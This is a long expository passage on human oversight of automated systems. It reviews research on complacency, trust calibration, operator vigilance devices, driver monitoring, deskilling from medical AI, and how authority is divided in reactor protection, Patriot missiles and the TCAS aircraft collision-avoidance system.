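Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that researchers needed to measure checking directly, and pointed to experiments that did. In one, people ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults, and the computer recorded which readings they opened before accepting a diagnosis. They opened fewer than they needed to verify it. This result answers part of the objection, but verifying every diagnosis would be too much checking if the aid were almost never wrong. Whether a supervisor is complacent depends on how much harm an undetected failure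 would do, and an experimenter can't easily reproduce that harm in a laboratory.

### More automation, harder failures

In the studies so far, people usually kept the final decision. Designers can give the automation more of the work, either by automating later stages, such as deciding and acting, or by giving it more authority within a stage. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) calls this the *degree of automation* and combines 18 experiments to study the effects of increasing it.

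Routine performance improved and workload tended to fall as automation increased. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood less of what the system was doing. These losses were most likely when the automation selected actions rather than only interpreting information. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder. It resembles Bainbridge's argument but adds a point at which the danger seems to increase.

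An operator whose software displays "probable blockage in the outlet" must still decide whether to open the vent, so she has to think about the pressure and the flow. If the software instead recommends opening the vent, she can agree without thinking about either, and if the recommendation is wrong, she has less understanding of the situation to work from. This explanation is plausible, but a meta-analysis of 18 experiments with different tasks can support it only indirectly.

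Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the trade-off the meta-analysis predicts would hold in real control rooms. Kaber had pointed out that individual experiments gave inconsistent results. In their reply, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so they preferred to learn from observations in complex settings. In 2020 they published a test with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the trade-off.

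This could be because professional operators, unlike most laboratory participants, know the process, follow emergency procedures and work in crews, so they have sources of information other than the automation. Studies of professionals are also usually small, and a small study can miss a real effect. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off model and argues that refining it can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Designers could reasonably treat the lumberjack effect as a risk to test for in each control room, without assuming that it is present or absent.

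### How trust grows and falls

Much of the research explains people's use of automation by how much they trust it. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could control the pumps by hand or leave them to an automatic controller. Trust fell when a pump developed a fault, and it fell further when the fault was larger. It then recovered gradually over later runs, even when the fault continued, as people learned to work around it.

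In 1994 Lee and Moray found that people tended to use an automatic controller when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and to take over when they trusted themselves more. A supervisor who knows she has lost her manual skill may therefore leave a machine in charge even after she has begun to doubt it.

People's trust in automation does not closely predict how much they use it. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes experiments in which Victor Riley let students choose whether an automated system would classify characters as letters or numbers. Between 35% and 50% of them used it, depending on their workload, and the share did not drop after the system failed. When Riley repeated the test with pilots, a third of them used the automation throughout the period when it was failing. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a meta-analysis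 by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it. Changes in reliability also affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence. Asking supervisors how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are checking it.

### What calibrated trust means

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See gave the usual account of appropriate trust in automation. They defined trust as a person's attitude of expecting that something will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could be harmed. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads people to misuse the automation, and too little leads them to disuse it.

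It is tempting to conclude that a person should follow an aid as often as it is right, but that is a mistake. Suppose an aid chooses between turning left and turning right, and it is correct 87% of the time. If a navigator cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, she will be right 87% of the time by always following it. If she follows a random 87% of recommendations and does the opposite of the others, she will be right in

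0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 77%

of cases. Rejecting advice helps only if she can pick out the wrong recommendations better than chance. Lee and See had a related idea, *resolution*, for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone with well-calibrated trust on average may still trust the aid in exactly the wrong situations.

People often reject advice that they would do better to follow. In an earlier experiment that Pharmer and colleagues describe, students used an aid that was 87% reliable to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. They followed its advice only 71% of the time, although they passed the other ship at more than twice the distance when they did. Doctors may have a similar problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning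 and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Too little trust is only one possible reason for the small gain, since the trial used written cases and the doctors may not have known how to question the model well.

A supervisor can ignore a machine's good advice in one setting and follow its bad advice in another. Warning supervisors not to trust the machine may make them follow less bad advice but ignore more good advice.

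### Explanations and confidence scores

A person supervising an automated aid would do better with some way to tell when it is likely to be wrong. Designers often propose explaining how the aid reaches its recommendations or showing a confidence level for each one. Dratsch suggested both after the mammography experiment, according to RSNA.

Pharmer and colleagues tested versions of these ideas with the ship-steering task. In their first experiment, 72 students took part online. The experimenters explained beforehand that the aid considered safe distance, route efficiency and the international rules for avoiding collisions. The aid gave the wrong direction in four of the 32 situations that required a turn. Students followed it more often than in the earlier experiment and steered more safely.

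The comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation, because the aid had changed too. In the earlier experiment, the aid did not take into account the collision rules, which favour turning right. Students followed 89% of its recommendations to turn right but only 63% of those to turn left. The new aid favoured right turns, so students may have followed it more at least partly because it agreed more often with rules they had already learned.

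The second experiment was a cleaner test of confidence scores, since only half of the students saw them. The scores brought no benefit. Students also followed the aid less on harder problems, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected the opposite. The aid made more mistakes on those problems, which seems to have reduced students' trust in it.

Other research is more favourable to explanations. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which making automation more transparent greatly improved the accuracy of people working with it. The analysis combined several kinds of transparency, including showing people the raw data behind a recommendation. Supervisors can use raw data to check the recommendation, whereas a confidence score is another output of the system they are supposed to be checking.

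General education about AI has not reliably stopped people from following wrong automated advice. Sánchez reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy, but considers such results preliminary.

Confidence scores also cannot alert people to a miss when the automation does not display them. The commercial AI in the mammography pilot study marked suspicious areas and scored each from 0 to 100, but it displayed only areas that scored at least 10. A low score could give a reader reason to doubt the mark beside it. If the AI scored a cancer below 10, however, the reader saw no mark or score there to prompt a second look.

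## Keeping supervisors attentive and skilled

Supervisors can fall asleep or forget how to do the job without the machine, and a clearer display solves neither problem. Several industries therefore monitor the supervisor as well as the process, or make supervisors practise work that the automation normally does. Railways began monitoring drivers early because a train keeps moving after its driver collapses.

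### The train driver's vigilance device

The simplest safeguard is a *dead-man's pedal*, which the driver must hold down to keep the train running. If he collapses and his foot slips off, the train brakes. But an unconscious driver's legs can be heavy enough to hold the pedal down. This probably happened in 2003 at Waterfall, south of Sydney, when a driver had a heart attack and his train left the track on a curve, killing seven people.

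A *vigilance device*, or alerter, requires the train driver to act repeatedly. In the American version, as the NTSB describes it, a timer runs while the driver leaves the controls alone. When it reaches a set limit, a light and a sound prompt the driver to press a reset button. If the driver does not respond, the device stops the train.

The vigilance device checks only at intervals whether the driver can still press a button. Niki Mok, writing about British trains, gives the delay as one minute, in which a train at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 1.7 kilometres. In 2002 a driver in New Plymouth, New Zealand, briefly dozed off while bringing in a freight train and hit a stationary locomotive. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) concluded in *Express freight Train 530 collision with stationary shunt locomotive* that the vigilance system could not detect such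 a short lapse quickly enough.

Drivers can also press the button without being properly awake. *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes an example. Before dawn on 2 March 2024, a driver near Port Hedland, on a fourth consecutive night shift, started moving a loaded ore train, intending to stop 200 metres behind the train in front. The vigilance device would have applied the brakes if the driver had fainted and stopped responding. But the driver acknowledged all four of its alerts, the last one 14 seconds before the collision, and afterwards remembered none of them. The train was moving slowly and nobody was hurt.

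Fully alert drivers can form the habit too. *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) describes an Italian study of a driver who passed a stop signal after acknowledging a warning about it. Many experienced drivers on that railway kept a finger on the button so they could silence the sound immediately, often without looking at the display that explained it.

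Ozdemir and colleagues then tested nine American drivers in a simulator for up to six hours each and found no habituation (a weaker response to a repeated alert). The sample was small, and the measure is also a problem, since the Port Hedland driver responded to every alert too. A reflex can be as quick as a considered response, so reaction times cannot show whether a driver has looked at the track.

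After the collision, the mine's owner, BHP, proposed sounding the alert at random intervals and requiring different inputs for consecutive resets. Random timing would stop drivers from pressing to a rhythm, but they could still respond to the sound by reflex. Varying the input seems more promising, though a correct response would still show only that the driver could operate the device, not that he was watching for the train ahead.

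### Fictitious threats at the baggage scanner

Airport security tests its supervisors, the baggage screeners, during their real work. *Threat image projection* (TIP) software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener does not know which images the software has altered, and presses a button when she sees a threat. If the threat was fictitious, the software displays a message saying so and the bag moves on. It also displays a message if she misses a fictitious threat. If she reports a threat and no message appears, she treats it as real.

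Threat image projection (TIP) is partly meant to keep screeners from missing threats because they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A screener might work for years without seeing a bomb. If the software adds the image of a threat to one bag in 50, she has a reason to keep looking and not to start requiring stronger evidence before she reports something.

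The other purpose of projecting threats is to score the screener. Real threats are too rare to calculate a hit rate from, but projected ones add up quickly. A screener who detects 80% of projected threats could easily score anywhere from 64% to 96% on 25 of them, but would usually score between 76% and 84% on 400. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger found in 2005 that individual scores were reliable only when managers combined several months of data and used a large library of images. Managers also need to count false alarms, since a screener could score 100% by reporting every bag.

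A high TIP score shows that a screener can find the threats in the image library, but she may learn to recognise those pictures, and a new kind of bomb may look like none of them. TIP also does not test the rest of the checkpoint. In 2015, American news media reported that undercover inspectors had carried mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Some inspectors had hidden the items on their bodies, so the figure does not measure how often screeners detect threats in X-ray images.

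Testing screeners with fictitious threats can also cause an emergency. In April 2006 a screener in Atlanta reported a suspicious device, and the software failed to display the message that it was fictitious. The authorities evacuated the security area for about two hours while they searched for the device.

### Hands and eyes in partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Many cars use the steering wheel to check whether the driver is paying attention. A torque sensor detects the slight resistance of a hand on the wheel, and a capacitive sensor detects touch. Both measure contact, which a driver can maintain while reading a phone. Some owners have fooled torque sensors by hanging a weight on the wheel.

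The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported in 2024 on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually nudged the wheel within three seconds. Warnings that escalated because the driver had not responded fell by 64% after the first week. The drivers may have become more attentive, but learning to nudge the wheel on cue would have produced the same fall.

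A camera facing the driver comes closer to measuring attention. It tracks where the head and eyes are pointed, usually with infrared light so that it works at night, and the car warns the driver when they look away for too long. It can detect a driver who is reading a phone with one hand on the wheel. Cars with GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise already use such systems, and the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) has sponsored research on adapting them to locomotive cabs.

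Sunglasses or a raised arm can block the camera's view. A driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else is a harder problem. Such inattention may be why the drivers in Greenlee's study missed more hazards over time, even though watching was their only task. The camera also has to trigger a response. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a camera that recorded its operator looking down but did not warn her.

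### Tesla's recall and the rules in 2026

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that Autopilot's controls for keeping drivers engaged might not prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent the cars a software update. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

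NHTSA published its findings on Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, killing 14 people. In 59 crashes, drivers missed a hazard that had been visible for at least five seconds, long enough for an attentive driver to react. These counts don't show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. The agency called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that people could use on so many kinds of road.

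At the same time, the agency opened a second inquiry to determine whether the recall had worked. Cars had crashed after receiving the update, and preliminary tests of updated cars had raised concerns. One part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. The least attentive drivers could therefore be the ones without that safeguard.

Since 7 July 2026, every new car registered in the EU has needed a system that monitors the driver's eyes and warns of distraction. At 50 kilometres an hour or more, it must warn a driver who has looked down, for example at a phone in their lap, for 3.5 seconds. At lower speeds, the warning may come after six seconds. A United Nations regulation for driver-assistance systems, in force since 2024, sets a five-second limit on looking away. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 97 metres in 3.5 seconds and 139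 metres in five, so a driver can still hit something before the first warning.

Safety ratings put pressure on carmakers where the law does not. The IIHS gives its best rating only to systems that monitor both the driver's hands and eyes and meet requirements on warnings and emergency slowing. In its first round of ratings, in March 2024, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor and none good. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, has awarded points under its 2026 rules to cars that track the driver's eyes and adjust their assistance when the driver is distracted or unresponsive.

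### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Monitoring devices can detect that a supervisor has stopped looking, but they give her no reason to doubt a machine that has always been right. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tried to give people that reason through training in the spacecraft experiment, where a computer recorded how they checked an aid's diagnoses. All 24 participants learned that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training.

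Participants who had seen the aid fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still incompletely. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the main test, some participants followed it, and they tended to be those who checked least. Experiencing a failure first-hand was thus more effective than a warning in the instructions.

The benefit seems to depend on the kind of failure trainees experience. In a companion experiment, Bahner, Manzey and Stefanie Elepfandt exposed trainees to an alarm that sometimes stayed silent. This made them more careful about alarms failing to sound, but not about wrong diagnoses. A training programme would therefore have to cover each important way the automation can fail, including some its designers may not have thought of.

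The effect may also fade, because a trainee who saw several failures in one afternoon may come to expect fewer over months of faultless operation, much as people on watch adjust to rare signals. A laboratory experiment cannot show how often trainees would need a refresher.

### Giving the task back for ten minutes

Another approach is to switch the automation off from time to time. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with the flight simulator from the earlier complacency experiments. After 40 minutes, some participants had to monitor the engine gauges without the automated routine for ten minutes before it took over again.

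All the groups were poor at noticing the routine's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some people then did the job themselves, and over the remaining 40 minutes they caught significantly more failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated throughout. It made little difference whether the experimenters gave the task back to everyone in a group at a fixed time or only to people who had been monitoring badly.

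Ten minutes of manual work is a small effort for such an improvement, but the experiment does not establish why it helped. Watching the gauges may have reminded people what a failure looked like. The change of routine may also have refreshed them, as a telephone call did for Mackworth's watchers. A control group given a different interruption would have helped to separate these explanations.

The method also requires a task that people can safely do by hand, which rules out the more complex monitors. Every handover risks a gap in which neither the person nor the automated system is doing the task.

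### What pilots forget

Short periods of manual control may restore attention, but skills can decline over months or years. Bainbridge expected operators to lose the fine manual control that distinguishes an expert from a novice. In 2014, however, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation, and most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step, and recognising instrument failures.

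However, hand-control skills can also weaken without practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a test by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a precision approach by hand than total flying experience. Pilots with more recent practice may have differed in other ways, so the study cannot show how much any one pilot would improve by flying manually more often.

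In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and routine operations, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Medicine has less evidence. Sánchez looked for direct evidence that medical AI had weakened clinicians' unaided performance and found only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare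 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

The share of these unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

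Nobody had randomly assigned doctors or centres to be exposed to AI, so something else that changed in those months could have caused the decline. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors might find less. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists, and accept that it could have affected the result. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they started highest, as one would expect if some of those starting rates had been high by chance.

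The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and eight cancers compared with six. If they did miss more growths than before, the extra ones may therefore have been mostly less dangerous, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that when a tool reliably does one part of an examination, doctors may move their effort to other parts. They considered this shift unsafe only if nobody preserves the ability to work without the tool. Another letter cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when AI was on. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their own study as a source of hypotheses and called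 for rigorous trials.

A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

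| | Before AI | AI period, with AI | AI period, without AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | no data |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | no data | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | no data | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on AI enough to lose skill, since it did not raise their detection rate. The inexperienced group benefited from AI, but some of its members performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period, which makes a moderate change in either direction hard to detect.

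A doctor who has lost skill needs practice, but one who has got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks may only need to search deliberately on days when the AI is switched off.

### How much practice to require

An organisation can let skills decline without anyone being careless. Gan and Gan model an organisation that pays for staff to practise checking work that an automated checker also examines. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches while it is running, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their example, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. But when it fails, staff used to the weak checker detect 75% of errors, while those used to the strong one detect 21.5%. These figures depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting, and real figures could be very different. The mechanism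 still gives a reason for Bainbridge's advice to spend most on training where automation is most successful.

Retraining staff after a failure comes too late to prevent the first errors. Gan and Gan calculate that if staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, the organisation must start with about 37% more skill than the minimum it needs.

Some regulators therefore require recent practice. An American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also practise specified emergencies every year, on a simulator where necessary. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. A pilot could meet that rule by flying manually for only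 a few minutes at each end of three flights, which would give little practice at the navigation and diagnosis that Casner's pilots found hardest.

Hospitals have begun to discuss similar requirements. Eye News reports that eye specialists in London and flight-safety staff at Lufthansa have proposed minimum amounts of unaided practice, simulations of AI failures, and unannounced breaks from AI during routine work. They also warn that doctors who train with AI from the start may never learn to work without it. Unannounced breaks would measure what clinicians can do alone, but if the AI helps, patients treated during a break would receive worse care. Simulation could measure the same skill without affecting patients, provided the simulated cases are as varied and as rarely abnormal as real ones.

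## Who acts on a warning: authority and aircraft collision avoidance

Even a skilled and attentive supervisor can be too slow. Whether she should act on a warning depends mainly on how fast the danger develops, and then on how much harm a mistaken action would do. Engineers have long faced this choice with aircraft collision avoidance equipment, because pilots have less than a minute to respond, and they have revised the division of work between pilots and equipment several times.

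### Four ways to divide authority

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. For monitors, four arrangements cover most cases:

| The machine | Example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| informs | A horn sounds when a vessel passes 10 bar | Diagnoses, decides and acts |
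| advises | Software recommends opening the vent | Accepts or rejects the advice |
| acts unless vetoed | A locomotive's vigilance device brakes unless the driver presses a button | Stops the action in time, if it is wrong |
| acts alone | A trip cuts the feed at 12 bar | Deals with the consequences |

Suppose the plant operator needs two minutes to check her gauges and open the vent, and the vent needs another minute to bring the pressure down. If the pressure rises by 1 bar a minute, she has five minutes between the alarm at 10 bar and a possible burst at 15, so a horn is enough. If it rises by 1 bar a second, she has five seconds, which is too little time however well she is trained. A recommendation would save some of the time she spends on diagnosis, and an automatic action with a veto would save nearly all of it. But the veto is useful only if she can recognise a mistake before the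 time runs out. Otherwise the machine is in effect acting alone, though she may still be blamed for the result.

Some arrangements are therefore too slow to use. The choice among the rest depends on what happens if the machine is wrong, which differs sharply between nuclear reactors and air-defence missiles.

### Reactor shutdown

A nuclear reactor's protection system acts without waiting for an operator. When enough of its channels detect that pressure, temperature, coolant flow or power has passed a limit, it cuts the current to the electromagnets that hold up the control rods. In a typical pressurised water reactor, the rods fall into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. They also fall if the power supply fails. An unnecessary shutdown interrupts electricity generation and puts some strain on the equipment, but it leaves the reactor in a safer state, so engineers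 can let the system act on its own despite the risk of false alarms.

Just after shutdown, the fuel still produces about 6% of its full-power heat, and the plant has to keep cooling it. Designers automate the first part of this cooling too. Under a common rule, long established in Germany, the plant should need no action from its operators for the first 30 minutes of an accident. Other countries have used shorter periods, some of which depend on the type of accident. Engineers have to automate every safety action needed within this period, which gives the operators time to work out what has happened.

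The allowance protects the plant from slow operators, but not from operators who act early on a wrong diagnosis. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, cut the flow from the automatic emergency pumps within minutes.

People can also step in when an automatic shutdown fails. On 25 February 1983, the circuit breakers at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey did not open when the protection system sent its shutdown signal. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, through a different mechanism in the same breakers. Investigators later found that the automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had happened to press the manual button at almost the same moment.

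### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them with software. In one mode the crew approve each launch, and in another the system fires by itself unless they intervene. It has an automatic mode because the crew may not have time to discuss a launch when a ballistic missile is incoming, especially if several arrive together.

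On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's software had classified the descending aircraft as a missile attacking the battery's radar. Its criteria for that class were too broad, and the Tornado gave no friendly identification signal, probably because of an electrical fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they approved the launch themselves. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not easily check the classification with anyone else.

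On 2 April another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the battery's display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Officers ordered the launchers made ready, intending to decide themselves whether to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched at once.

Human approval therefore failed to prevent the error in the first case, and the second involved no approval at all. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, an American advisory panel, pointed to the number of opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties among 60 Patriot units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Patriots had engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Even a very small chance of misclassifying an aircraft each time would probably have led to a shootdown.

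The Patriot crews had about as little time to act as reactor operators do, but they had no safe default. Firing on a friendly aircraft kills its crew, and holding fire against a real missile may kill people on the ground. A veto helps little unless the Patriot crew also has an independent way to identify the target.

### The search for a collision warning

On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Airlines and the US government began looking for a device that could warn pilots when air traffic control had failed to keep aircraft apart.

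Wynbrandt's *Collision Avoidance Systems* traces the central calculation to a paper that J. S. Morrell of the Bendix company had published the year before. Instead of the distance between two aircraft, Morrell used the time remaining until they are closest. Dividing the distance by the speed at which it is shrinking gives the approximate time, which engineers call *tau*. Two miles may be ample when one aircraft is slowly catching up with another, but it leaves only eight seconds when two aircraft approach head-on at jet speeds.

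According to an FAA booklet on the collision avoidance system that pilots use today, the first designs tried to detect other aircraft without their cooperation. These designs proved impractical because the two aircraft had no reliable way to agree on compatible manoeuvres, so both might climb and still collide.

By the early 1970s, three companies had designed systems in which aircraft exchanged signals. The main weakness of these systems, as GAO's *FAA's Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* explained to Congress in 1988, was that they protected an aircraft only from others carrying the same equipment. The FAA and the airlines also expected too many unnecessary alarms near busy airports.

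The FAA chose another approach in 1976, using the *transponders* that many aircraft already carried. A transponder is a radio that replies to signals from air traffic control radar, often with the aircraft's altitude. More than 100,000 aircraft had one, about 65% of the American fleet, so the first airline to buy the new device would immediately gain protection against most of them. Harman (1989) adds in *TCAS* that owners of small aircraft would have had little reason to buy a special transponder that only helped other people's collision warnings.

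The Los Angeles Times' *Collision-Avoidance Gear* (1986) reported that one of the FAA's chief researchers recommended the transponder approach even though he thought Honeywell's rival design could be highly effective by 1983 or 1984. James Pope, an FAA official, accused the agency of rejecting a better system in favor of its own plans, but a government investigation found no misconduct. Development was slower than the FAA had expected. The transponders used signals designed for ground radar, and in the air their replies overlapped and echoed off the sea.

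In 1981 the FAA named its design the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. The version for airliners, TCAS II, recommends only climbs, descents and limits on climbing or descending. The pilots' union wanted the FAA to skip it in favour of TCAS III, which would also recommend turns. John O'Brien, the union's safety director, warned that one aircraft's sudden descent could set off a chain of conflicts among the aircraft below it that were waiting to land. But recommending turns required an accurate bearing to the other aircraft, which the antennas could not reliably provide, and TCAS III never entered airline service.

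### From detection to advice

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how TCAS detects and resolves a conflict. TCAS sends a signal once a second and times the replies from nearby transponders to measure their distance. Successive distances give the closing speed, and dividing distance by closing speed gives tau. The software also compares altitudes, since aircraft on crossing paths may be safely above and below each other. Tau alone would miss some dangers. Two aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 10 knots have a tau of three minutes, yet a small turn could bring them together in seconds. The software therefore uses a minimum distance as well.

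The first alert is a *traffic advisory*, a spoken "traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted collision. The pilots then look for the other aircraft and prepare to respond. If the danger persists, a *resolution advisory* follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, with an instruction such as "climb, climb" and a display of the vertical speeds to fly and avoid. The longer times apply at higher altitudes.

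TCAS selects the resolution advisory in two steps. It first projects what would happen if the aircraft climbed or descended, and chooses the direction that gives more separation. Each projection assumes that the pilot begins to respond after 5 seconds, that the aircraft accelerates at 0.25 g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute, and that the other aircraft continues in a straight line. TCAS then selects the mildest instruction in that direction that gives enough separation, for instance at least 400 feet. An aircraft already descending may only need to descend more slowly.

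When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange radio messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Each transponder has a unique number. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the lower number keeps its advisory and the other reverses.

TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it has no information about storms or the controller's instructions. Kuchar and Drumm cite these gaps as a major reason regulators certified it only to advise. The pilots have to consider what the equipment cannot detect, and they have only a few seconds to do so.

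### Twenty-four seconds

Suppose two airliners at the same altitude are flying towards each other at 450 knots each. They are 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, so

tau = 6 / 900 hours = 24 seconds

At cruising altitude, the traffic advisory would normally come 48 seconds before closest approach, when the aircraft are 12 miles apart, and the resolution advisory at 35 seconds, when they are 8.75 miles apart. But if one aircraft has only just turned towards the other, the resolution advisory may come with 24 seconds left.

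A vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute is 25 feet a second. At a quarter of the force of gravity, the aircraft takes about 3 seconds to reach it, which costs about 39 feet compared with climbing at full speed from the start. If the pilot takes d seconds to respond, the height gained before the aircraft meet is

25 × (24 − d) − 39 feet

| Delay before responding | Height gained |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 536 feet |
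| 5 seconds | 436 feet |
| 10 seconds | 311 feet |
| 15 seconds | 186 feet |

With the assumed 5-second delay, one aircraft's climb is just enough to provide 400 feet of separation. If the other aircraft descends in the same way, the separation doubles. A pilot who waits for the controller to confirm the advisory before responding could easily lose 10 seconds, or 250 feet. If the controller gives the opposite instruction, the pilot has no time to find out which is right, so it is important to decide beforehand which one to follow.

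### Simulators, airline trials and a law

The FAA first tested TCAS in airline service with its displays hidden from the pilots so that it could not affect the flights, an arrangement known as *shadow mode*. From late 1981, Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype this way for about 900 hours while observers recorded when it issued advisories and whether they were appropriate.

*Comprehensive Test and Evaluation of the Dalmo Victor TCAS II Industry Prototype* (Rehmann, 1986) reports the next stage, in which 13 pilots flew with a prototype on an FAA aircraft. The pilots judged it useful in 91% of their ratings but necessary in only 63%. The flights also exposed a dangerous fault in the wording of advisories, which could begin with "don't" or "limit", followed by "climb" or "descend". Some pilots missed the first word and tried to manoeuvre in the wrong direction, so the FAA changed the phrase to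 "limit vertical rate".

NASA then studied airline crews in flight simulators. NASA's *Collision Avoidance System* reports that pilots could respond correctly within the allowed five seconds, and within two seconds when an advisory changed. The pilots preferred a display with a green zone for the vertical speed to fly as well as a red one for speeds to avoid, and the results led to that display's adoption. These studies showed what pilots can do in an experiment about collision warnings, but not how quickly they would respond on an ordinary flight.

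In 1987 Piedmont flew an improved prototype for about 1,200 hours with the displays visible, and pilots could follow the advisories in clear weather. United and Northwest then flew near-final equipment for roughly 4,500 hours between them. The trials led to further software changes, mostly to reduce unnecessary alerts.

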